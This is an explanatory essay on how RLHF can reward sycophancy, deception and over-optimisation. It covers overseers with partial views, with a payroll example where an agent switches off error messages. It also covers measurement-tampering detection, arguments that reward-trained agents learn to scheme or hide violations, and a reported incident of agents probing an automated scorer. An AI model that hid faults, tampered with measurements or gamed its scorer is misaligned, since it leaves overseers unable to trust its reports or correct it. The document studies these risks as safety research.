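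*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend both choices. They say that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage imitates real raters, who don't have time to check a long document. The second defence is reasonable for raters in a hurry, but it doesn't explain why the model should see too little to answer.

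The critique weakens the evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but people with three minutes and a financial incentive still accepted most of the wrong answers they saw from the trained models. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters, so nobody knows how often people would accept the 28% of answers that their corrected model still got wrong. They also reran only one of the three setups. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were shortened, and they did not test how much that mattered.

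### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, such as agreeing with a mistaken belief or praising poor work. Hiring raters with a wider range of opinions may not correct for it. If raters write their own prompts, a supporter and an opponent of the night shift may each prefer the answer that agrees with them. They make opposite mistakes about the night shift, but both reward the model for agreeing with whoever is asking.

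Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons between answers and found that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of selection by about 6%, according to *PARROT* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for sycophancy. People don't seem to notice the sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

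A 6% bias rarely outweighs a large difference in quality, but it can decide between answers that otherwise seem equally good. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of rater bias and proves that it predicts when a reward model will favour agreement over correctness.

Agreeing with a user is a mistake only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid user claims from invalid ones in three large collections of human preferences. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid, then rated how far each answer agreed with it, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the claim, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

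| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. This counts against the simple explanation that models flatter people because raters like it. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception, since its voters favoured agreement most strongly when users had made invalid claims about morals or relationships.

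The raters in the three collections had different roles. Chatbot Arena gathers votes from members of the public on answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF used paid workers, who chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The prompts also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the people, the instructions or the examples caused the different results. Higher stakes had no consistent effect on the gap, which rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

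If most users in a dataset are right, raters are mostly correct to prefer agreement, but a model trained on their preferences could still learn to agree regardless of whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training, and giving more weight to cases that call for correction.

These results depend on the AI grader's accuracy. It matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. Its 8% error rate is large compared with some of the gaps in the table, although two other AI graders found an overall preference in the same direction. All three graders could agree because they overrate the same kind of answer.

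Developers can also introduce a bias towards agreement through the instructions they give an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using judge instructions that emphasised these values, and compared it with one trained using instructions that played them down. The model trained with the values emphasised agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. Values picked at random moved the result in both directions, so giving an AI judge a stated value does not always increase sycophancy.

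### Disagreement about facts and about values

When raters disagree about a fact, such as whether a depot's staff are paid for all their hours, at least one of them is wrong, and the payslips and shift records can show who. Raters can also disagree about a question with no settled standard, such as whether to abolish the night shift, even when they all understand the facts, because they give different weight to wages, sleep and family life.

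Bhattacharjee and colleagues build this distinction into their grader. They call a claim invalid if evidence refutes it, and contested if substantial evidence or expert opinion exists on both sides. Claims based on faith, values or a moral framework have their own category, as do personal experiences nobody else can verify. A contested claim about facts may still have a correct answer that experts will eventually find, so disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no ground truth.

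Adding raters helps in different ways with questions of fact and questions of preference. Suppose 60 of 100 employees want to keep the night shift and 40 want to abolish it. Asking 10,000 people would give a more precise estimate of how many hold each view. It would not show that the 40% had made a mistake, as it might if the question were whether a payslip was correct. If the company records only the majority's answer, it treats the minority's view like an error, and a model trained on those records may learn to give the majority's answer to everyone. The result also depends on whom the company asks, since night workers, managers and customers might all vote differently.

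A split vote looks the same in the data whether it comes from carelessness, missing information or different values. Developers can learn more about the cause by asking the raters again. Someone who pressed the wrong button will probably give a different answer the second time. Someone who lacked a relevant fact may change their verdict after learning it. A rater who knows the relevant facts and gives the same answer again may hold different values, although people can also be stubborn about facts.

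Many tasks involve both kinds of question. If the agent writes a report recommending an end to the night shift, raters can check whether the wage costs and accident figures are correct, but they have to judge for themselves whether the savings justify the lost income. If each rater gives the whole report a single score, a low score could mean that the figures are wrong or that the rater would have made a different choice.

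## Outputs that change what the overseer sees

Raters can misjudge an output even when they see all of it. A system's behaviour can also change what they see. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by showing people short video clips and asking which showed the better attempt. The hand learned to position itself between the ball and the camera, where it seemed to be grasping the ball.

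The training method came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which showed that people could teach a system complex behaviours while giving feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. The method does not require the hand to have any concept of a camera or of people watching. Clips in which it covered the ball looked like successful grasps, so people chose them, and training made the movement more common. More raters would not have helped, because they would all have watched the same video. The researchers added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, but only because someone had noticed the problem.

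### Yudkowsky's points 18 and 19

Two points in Yudkowsky's list for MIRI generalise from cases like this to any reward based on what people observe. Point 18 can be set out in five steps:

1. An output affects the world, some of the effects reach the people in charge, and they give a reward.
2. The reward may be high because the system did the task. It may also be high because the system deceived or corrupted those people, or replaced them with something else that issues rewards.
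3. The reward is the same number in each case.
4. A system that has perfectly learned to seek high reward has therefore not necessarily learned to do the task.
5. A powerful enough system that strongly optimises for the reward will take control of its source and kill the people who might interfere.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, and the robot hand is a harmless example of them. They show that a reward is not a perfect ground truth, though it could still be right nearly all the time. The fourth step follows if the system does seek reward. The fifth also requires two things that experiments with a robot hand provide no evidence about: the system must be able to overpower people, and doing so must bring more reward, or more secure reward, than doing the task.

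In point 19, Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to use the inputs and rewards a system is trained on to direct its goals at particular things in the world that produces them. He gives the example of a webcam, where no known rule for scoring the picture guarantees that every world producing a good picture is safe for the people outside the frame. He allows that a system's goals might come to refer to the world by accident, as human goals partly do.

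A second camera would have exposed the robot hand, but two cameras can also make a bad outcome look good. Auditors and doctors also work from evidence that can be faked, but they can usually rely on it because faking all of it is harder than being honest. The force of point 19 therefore depends largely on how hard it is for a given system to fake the right readings, compared with doing the task.

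### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF rewards in this situation. Their overseer sees some of what happened (partial observability) and forms a belief about the rest. The judgement J is then the value the overseer expects, averaged over everything that could have produced what they saw.

If J is higher than the true value V, the difference is an overestimation error. If V is higher, the difference is an underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, measured against the best possible behaviour:

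- **Deceptive inflation:** the system's behaviour increases the average overestimation error and also raises J.
- **Overjustification:** the behaviour reduces the average underestimation error but lowers V. The system gives up real value to make its work look as good as it is.

Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

The payroll program can serve as an example of both. Suppose it writes an error message to a log whenever it loses someone's hours, and the overseer judges the agent by the log alone. An attempted repair works 60% of the time. Correct pay is worth 10. A fault that still shows in the log is worth 0, because the company can correct the pay by hand. A hidden fault is worth −5, because nobody knows to correct it. The agent has three options. It can attempt the repair and leave the log as it is. It can attempt the repair and also print every payslip with its calculation,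 which proves whether the repair worked but subtracts 2 for the time spent reading them. Or it can leave the fault alone and switch off the error message.

A trusting overseer believes there is a hidden fault behind only 10% of clean logs, and so values a clean log at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5), or 8.5. An ordinary repair produces a clean log 60% of the time, so its average J is 5.1. Switching off the message always produces a clean log, so its average J is 8.5. A sceptical overseer, who believes there is a hidden fault behind half of clean logs, values a clean log at only 2.5.

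| What the agent does | Average V | Average J, trusting overseer | Average J, sceptical overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, ordinary log | 6 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Repair, every payslip printed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Switch off the error message | −5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |

The trusting overseer scores hiding the fault, by switching off the message, above fixing it, which is deceptive inflation. The sceptical overseer gives the printout the highest score even though the ordinary repair would have been worth more, which is overjustification. The top score shifts from hiding the fault to the printout when the overseer believes that 40% of clean logs hide a fault. The ordinary repair never gets the highest score at any level of trust, because it sometimes fails visibly and switching off the message never does.

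Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the overseer, and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons to learn from. If the best behaviour does not reach the highest J, the behaviour that does must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Average J minus average V equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The top-scoring behaviour has a higher average J and a lower average V than the best behaviour, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher average overestimation error, a lower average underestimation error, or both.

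An overseer who knew exactly how often the agent switched off the message would be right on average, and the gap between J and V would disappear. Lang and colleagues consider such an overseer unrealistic. Training also changes the agent, so an overseer whose belief was accurate at the start may be far too trusting by the end.

Developers who knew the overseer's beliefs could try to correct for them, but the judgements may not contain enough information. Suppose the agent never prints payslips, and the developers know that the overseer thinks 10% of clean logs hide a fault. The judgements show that a clean log is worth 8.5 more than a visible fault. If a visible fault counts as 0, this fits an overseer who values correct pay at 10 and a hidden fault at −5, but also one who values correct pay at 5 and a hidden fault at 40. An agent trained for the second overseer would hide every fault it could.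 More comparisons of the same logs cannot distinguish these overseers. If the agent prints payslips, the overseer can judge a successful repair separately, and the developers can then find the value of a hidden fault by subtraction.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on two small software-installation tasks with a simulated overseer. Standard RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four settings, while RLHF with the overseer's beliefs built in found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting was still ambiguous. The experimenter can look up a simulated overseer's beliefs, but real people's beliefs differ, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated system.

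### Asking the system what happened

The overseer could also ask the agent whether it switched off the message. The agent's internal calculations may well contain the answer, and alignment researchers call such information latent knowledge. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting it in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center.

In their example, a camera watches a vault that holds a diamond. An AI model predicts what the camera will show after various actions, and to predict well it may have to track the diamond's location. Developers then train a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases where people know whether the diamond is still there.

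Two reporters would do equally well in this training, because people were right about every case in it. As with Christiano's two ways of labelling videos, one reporter translates what the model has represented about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person looking at the camera would believe. If a thief has taken the diamond and fixed a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the second answers that it is safe.

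Adding harder cases to the training data can make things worse, because any labels from people fooled by the picture would favour the second reporter. Lang and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved. They also point out that a truthful reporter would have to translate between the model's concepts and human ones, which may not correspond.

### Experiments on measurement tampering

Researchers have made more progress on a narrower problem, measurement tampering, in which a system makes several measurements of a result look good although the result itself is bad. Such a system has information the overseer lacks, because the overseer can't tell that the measurements are false. *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, a post on the Alignment Forum, therefore treats detecting such tampering as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, and suggests that it may be the most important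 and tractable one.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for testing whether a detector can find tampering without labelled examples of it. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they may not be. The detector has to separate real successes from fake ones that look the same on every measurement. The researchers score the detector against correct answers withheld from it.

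The diamond dataset consists of short computer programs. In each, a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault. Three measurements then check for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in a description of the contents. In a fake success, the diamond is gone but all three checks pass. The training set had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake successes and 40% were real successes.

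The most successful method used examples of failed tampering. When some measurements are good and others bad, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state to separate these inconsistent cases from trusted ones. They applied the classifier to cases where every measurement was good. Another method looked for successes that seemed unusual compared with trusted ones.

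| Dataset | What a fake success looks like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | The program removes the diamond but all three checks pass | The two best methods ranked a real success above a fake one 93% and 91% of the time |
| Stories | An AI in a story forges evidence of profit for an auditor | The best method beat simple baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Unrelated edits imitate the edits that a condition should have triggered | The best method beat simple baselines but was well short of a detector trained on the true answers |
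| Function correctness | A wrong function passes all its tests | No method beat the simplest baselines |

Random guessing would rank a pair correctly 50% of the time. In the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues could also set a useful cut-off without the true answers. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the two best methods let through 3.8% and 3.5%. They write in one place that four methods came close to a detector trained on the true answers, but in another that none did.

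The methods failed on the dataset that most resembles ordinary software work. In one of its examples, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first one. It passes both of its tests, which check 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A wrong function like this leaves no trace of a failed attempt to tamper, and the best method for the diamond dataset relies on such traces. Roger and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the failure, but the models were also poor at predicting the test results.

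The success with diamonds may not carry over to real tampering either. The models were tiny by current standards, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. The researchers wrote the tampering code themselves from templates. Scrambling the words and symbols in the programs barely changed the results, which they took as a hint that the models mostly picked up patterns in the data rather than using their knowledge of code. No system was trying to escape detection. Training an agent against the detector would favour tampering that leaves fewer traces, and the best method depends on those traces.

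### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, agrees that a reward is not a ground truth about alignment but denies that it has to be one. In his view, point 18 shows that a system whose main goal was its own reward would be dangerous, but developers should not want such a system anyway. He thinks they need a reward that produces a system with good motives, whether or not that reward would be safe to maximise. He compares reward, which changes how the system thinks, to a chisel, which shapes a block without being a picture of the finished statue.

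Turner gives the example of teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws slightly. The treat doesn't describe the trainer's goal, but it helps to produce the behaviour the trainer wants. He also gives the example of people, whose brains have a reward system but who grow up caring about their families and their work, not just about stimulating that system.

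He makes a similar reply to point 19. Nobody knows how to make a system care reliably about a camera image or a reward signal, any more than about human welfare. He thinks it would be a mistake to assume that training by default produces a system that cares about the image or the signal.

Turner's reply weakens the step from "this reward can be gained by deception" to "a system trained on this reward will seek to deceive". It does not reduce the concern when deception has already earned rewards during training. The robot hand received approval for blocking the view, which reinforced the wrong behaviour. Turner himself regards rewards that instil unwanted values as the main difficulty. An agent that had switched off error messages a thousand times and received a high J each time would be a bad result on his account too.

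### Byrnes's argument for concealment

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of possible future brain-like AI, thinks that nearly all current rewards depend on the wrong things. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on a system's visible actions and the state of the world. RLHF rewards and rewards for winning games are behaviourist, but a reward for curiosity is not, because it depends on what the system has already learned.

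Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying can't be distinguished from a penalty for being caught lying. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to break a rule and gains 1 point each time it does. The overseer would notice 90 of these violations and deduct 5 points for each. An agent that always obeys gains nothing, and one that always breaks the rule loses 350 points overall. An agent that breaks the rule only when nobody will notice gains 10. Better monitoring shrinks this advantage but removes it only if the overseer catches everything. Byrnes expects the agent to end up motivated to follow rules unless it can get away with breaking them. He expects a capable agent to extend this to much worse behaviour, such as secretly copying itself out of the laboratory.

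Developers might respond by staging fake opportunities to misbehave and penalising any agent that takes them. Byrnes recommends such traps as a check, but doubts that they would remove the motive to misbehave. A prisoner whom the guards punish for several escape attempts still wants to leave, but he learns which attempts fail. Byrnes also doesn't expect training to settle on "follow rules" just because it is simpler than "follow rules unless unobserved", since systems already learn exceptions, such as that it is bad to touch the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

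Another objection is that developers routinely use RLHF and have not produced chatbots that plan coups. Byrnes replies that language models learn most of their abilities by predicting text, and that RLHF makes only limited changes to them. He is more worried about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has already produced models that lie and cheat, though he thinks it probably hasn't yet led to the kind of scheming he describes. His argument is about future systems that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning.

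Byrnes calls the simple form of his argument "not airtight", because training does not always find the strategy with the highest reward. In the comment *Doesn't the same argument you make for behaviorist RL failing apply*, a reader objects that an imperfect reward based on a system's internal state would fail in the same way. The reply accepts this for at least some such rewards. If so, basing rewards on internal state avoids the problem only if the readings are very good, and developers are still relying on a measurement that the system may learn to get round.

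### What evidence would decide between them

Good behaviour during training cannot show whether a system seeks reward or has habits shaped by reward. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* points out that both kinds of system would behave in highly rewarded ways. To distinguish them, researchers need to know what really happened in cases where the two would act differently.

Researchers could train an agent on repairs where every attempt at concealment fails, then give it a new and obvious way to hide a failure. An agent that had learned to value working repairs would not use the new method, while one that had learned to seek a high score would use it as soon as it recognised that it would work. A single case of concealment would not refute Turner, who accepts that training can instil bad values. But if agents hid failures this way after many different kinds of training, it would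 be hard to maintain that reward-seeking is only one of many possible results.

Researchers could test Byrnes's argument by training several copies of an agent, catching 50%, 90% or 99% of violations, and then counting the violations each copy commits when it has good reason to think nobody will notice. He would expect hidden violations to continue even as visible ones disappeared. If better monitoring also reduced the hidden ones to nearly zero, the agents would have generalised from "don't get caught" to "don't do it", which he thinks unlikely. The test would work only if the agents didn't suspect it, and contrary results from today's language models would be weak evidence against a claim about more powerful systems.

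There is some evidence from outside such experiments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that signs of motives resembling reward-seeking are starting to appear. The best-known recent case is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At the time, OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher investigated the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

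Yudkowsky's second step describes this kind of effort, since the agents were working on the source of the score instead of the task. Their motive is less clear. They may have wanted a high score for its own sake, or, as Turner's account would suggest, earlier training may have rewarded agents for studying how their work was checked, and they then did so out of habit. The investigation could not settle this because it did not cover earlier incidents during training.

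METR has since proposed that independent investigators look into such causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, one question would be whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. If they had, changing the rewards in those runs might remove it. If agents took an interest in the scorer without such training, that would be stronger evidence that they had come to care about the score itself.

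Such an investigation would also depend on what investigators can see. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long records to examine and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They noticed no specific cases of it lying in its analysis, but added that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred".

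## From judgements to a learned objective

In RLHF, the reward model extends raters' judgements to outputs that nobody has looked at, including some unlike any the raters saw. The harm from an error in its scores depends on how strongly training optimises for high scores.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects raters' choices between two answers to numerical scores. If answer A scores g points more than answer B, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

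P = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/β))

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses β for the amount of noise in raters' choices. As β increases, those choices depend less on the gap between the two answers' scores. When β is 1, raters choose answer A 50% of the time if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead and 95% if it is three points ahead.

Developers fit the reward model by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is −log P, where P is now the probability the model gave to the rater's choice (all logarithms here are natural). If A scores one point higher than B and the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores more strongly in the other direction.

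Over many comparisons of the same kind, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts how often raters choose each answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, raters chose the better answer 80% of the time in the 950 ordinary pairs, so the best-fitting gap is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points in favour of the better answer. In the other 50 pairs, the worse answer sounded more confident and raters chose it 70% of the time, so the best-fitting gap is 0.85 points in favour of the worse answer. More comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

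Developers then train the language model to raise its average score, usually while limiting how far it moves from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output the trained model writes, they divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the original, then average the logarithms of these ratios. For example, a model that stops writing half of its former outputs and doubles the probability of the rest has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69.

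### A small error under selection

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n candidates and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. Suppose 1% of candidates are worthless but score above all the others. Suppose also that the true value V of the other 99% is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model ranks them perfectly.

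This reward model would do well in an ordinary test. Only 1% of randomly chosen outputs would have a badly wrong score, and the model would pick the better answer in about 98% of random pairs. Selection makes the same error far more common, because the winner is worthless whenever at least one of the n candidates is, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance that the winner is worthless | Average V of the winner |
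|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.78 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.01 |

Selecting from more candidates raises the average V until there are about ten. Beyond that, the average V falls while the average score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

The result depends on how the worthless outputs score relative to the others. If both had the same distribution of scores, the winner would be worthless 1% of the time, however many candidates there were. If the worthless outputs scored lower, selection would remove nearly all of them. A developer therefore needs to know the error rate among the highest-scoring outputs, few of which appear in a random test.

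Reinforcement learning can search further than best-of-n sampling. Each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and the next batch comes from the updated model. After many updates, the model may often write outputs that the original would have produced once in a billion attempts.

### Error and regret

A reward model can have a small average error and still lead to the worst possible result. To show this, let R be the reward model's score for an output, and let V range from 0 for the worst output to 1 for the best. The expected error is the average absolute difference between R and V over the training distribution, which weights outputs by how often they appear in the training data. Regret is the V of the best possible behaviour minus the V of the behaviour that training selects.

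Now construct a reward model as follows:

1. Choose a worthless output that turns up in the training distribution with probability p.
2. Give that output a score of 1.1, and give every other output a score equal to its V.
3. The expected error is 1.1 × p, since only one output has the wrong score.
4. That output has the highest score, so a system that maximises R always produces it. The regret is 1, the largest possible.

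If p is one in a million, the expected error is about one in a million too. Language models have many such outputs, because among any million different worthless outputs, at least one must have a probability of one in a million or less. The construction shows that a low error allows such a reward model, but whether ordinary training produces one is an empirical question.

A reward model that is accurate on every output does guarantee low regret. If no score is wrong by more than ε, the regret is at most 2ε, because the model can overrate the output it scores highest by at most ε and underrate the best output by at most ε.

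A low average error is enough to establish this if the training distribution covers every output well. With 100 equally likely outputs and an expected error of 0.001, no score can be wrong by more than 0.1, so the regret is at most 0.2. A training distribution over text does not cover every output this well, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of 20 words.

Developers can also limit how much training changes the system. If no output becomes more than C times as likely as it was in the training distribution, the expected error grows by at most a factor of C. Best-of-n sampling meets this condition with C equal to n. In the example above, sampling ten candidates could therefore raise the share of worthless outputs from 1% to at most 10%, and it rose to 9.6%.

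Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove a related guarantee in *Correlated Proxies*. The guarantee requires only that the proxy, or substitute reward, correlates with the true reward under a base policy, which is how the system behaves before optimisation. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. In four realistic settings (traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and RLHF), optimising the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward below that of the base policy.

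Laidlaw and colleagues show that subtracting a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. They recommend the chi-squared divergence over KL. Chi-squared averages the probability ratio, rather than its logarithm, and subtracts 1, so it increases much more when rare outputs become common. If a model writes only outputs from a group that made up 1% of the base policy's outputs, the KL divergence is 4.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 99. If the group made up one in a million, KL only triples, to 13.8, while chi-squared rises to 999,999. They apply the penalty to the situations a system reaches as well as to its actions, since a small change in an action can lead to a new situation.

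Training with this penalty achieved a higher true reward than the base policy in every environment tested. But the penalty size required in the proof depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which developers cannot directly measure if they lack correct answers.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and goes back to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. In RLHF, over-optimisation is the stage at which true value falls as the score continues to rise.

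Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would take an enormous number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each one, and scored the results with the gold model. The experiments used GPT-3 models, and the exact numbers are now of historical interest, but later researchers still build on the paper's formulas.

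With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the change in gold score followed a different curve for each method:

- **Best-of-n sampling:** d × (α − β × d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d × (α − β × log d)

In these formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it (this β is unrelated to the noise in the Bradley–Terry formula). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 candidates. It would take about 24 million candidates to lose the whole gain.

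Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more data generally helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

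They attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The language model then writes answers far longer than any the reward model was trained on, where extra length no longer helps.

The gold score isn't V, however. The experiment leaves out the mistakes people would have made if they had labelled the answers, which would have been a further source of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues give the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball as an example of such a mistake. They also doubt that their formulas would hold for a system that could deliberately manipulate its reward model.

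Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score.

Aouad and colleagues have since measured how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. In their mathematical model, the gain in true value is at most:

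σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true value across outputs, K is the maximum allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the second term is 8.7, so increasing K above 8.7 cannot raise the limit without more data.

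For the experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score at any number of candidates. As predicted, this peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(log M), which is only 1.4 times as large for 300,000 comparisons as for 600.

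For the smallest reward model, a √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a log M curve explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish between them. Curves proportional to √M and M fitted much worse, explaining 80.3% and 57.1%. The trend also held when random errors changed 33.6% of the labels, which agrees with the earlier results on noisy labels. The experiment included no systematic errors by human raters, and the researchers reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a language model. They propose testing human preferences and real training next.

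### When maximising a proxy does no harm

Some imperfect scores are safe to maximise, so Goodhart's law does not always hold. Suppose the score is V plus an independent error, with V and the error both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that each extra point of score then brings, on average, Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error)) extra points of V. If the two variances are equal, V rises by half a point for each point of score. Selecting for higher scores therefore raises V by less than it raises the score, but on average V never falls. Since the gold scores in their experiment did fall, the errors there must have been of some other kind.

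Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that depend on V. In the normal case, V still rises without limit as long as it varies more than the error does. The correlation between score and V among the top-scoring outputs shrinks towards zero, but selecting for a higher score still helps, so they call this outcome benign. The normal case is unusually favourable to developers. The average relation between score and V is the same straight line for ordinary and extreme outputs, so developers can predict the effect of selection by testing ordinary outputs.

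Errors with heavy tails are more dangerous. In a normal distribution, values ten standard deviations from the average practically never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Pareto, the chance of exceeding a threshold falls by only a fixed factor each time the threshold doubles, so extreme errors are common enough to dominate the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful.

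How the errors relate to V also matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mostly in outputs with low V. As the required score rises, the average V of the outputs that reach it falls towards its minimum. In this case a lighter tail makes the average fall faster, contrary to what one might expect. A developer therefore could not work out how much optimisation is safe from the heaviness of the tail alone.

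Another safe case, from the proof by Aouad and colleagues, is an ideal reward model that scores each output at its expected true value, given all the comparisons. If nobody has compared an output with anything, its score is the average. Maximising this score cannot reduce V on average, because even the winning output's score is an unbiased estimate of its V. Over-optimisation occurs when a reward model gives unfamiliar outputs high scores that the data don't justify. But the ideal model is hard to build, because it needs a correct starting assumption about how value varies across outputs nobody has judged.

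In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which every good thing uses up limited resources. Maximising a score that covers only some good things pushes all the others to their minimum, because any resources spent on them could have raised the score. Neth points out that this need not make the world worse overall.

In one of his examples, true value is happiness plus beauty, but the score counts only happiness. Putting all resources into happiness yields 4.25 units of it and no beauty. If someone starts with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If they start with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to 4.25, although the best possible total is 6.64. In another example, one of two goods counts double and both take the same resources to produce. A score that covers only the more valuable good then leads to the best possible result.

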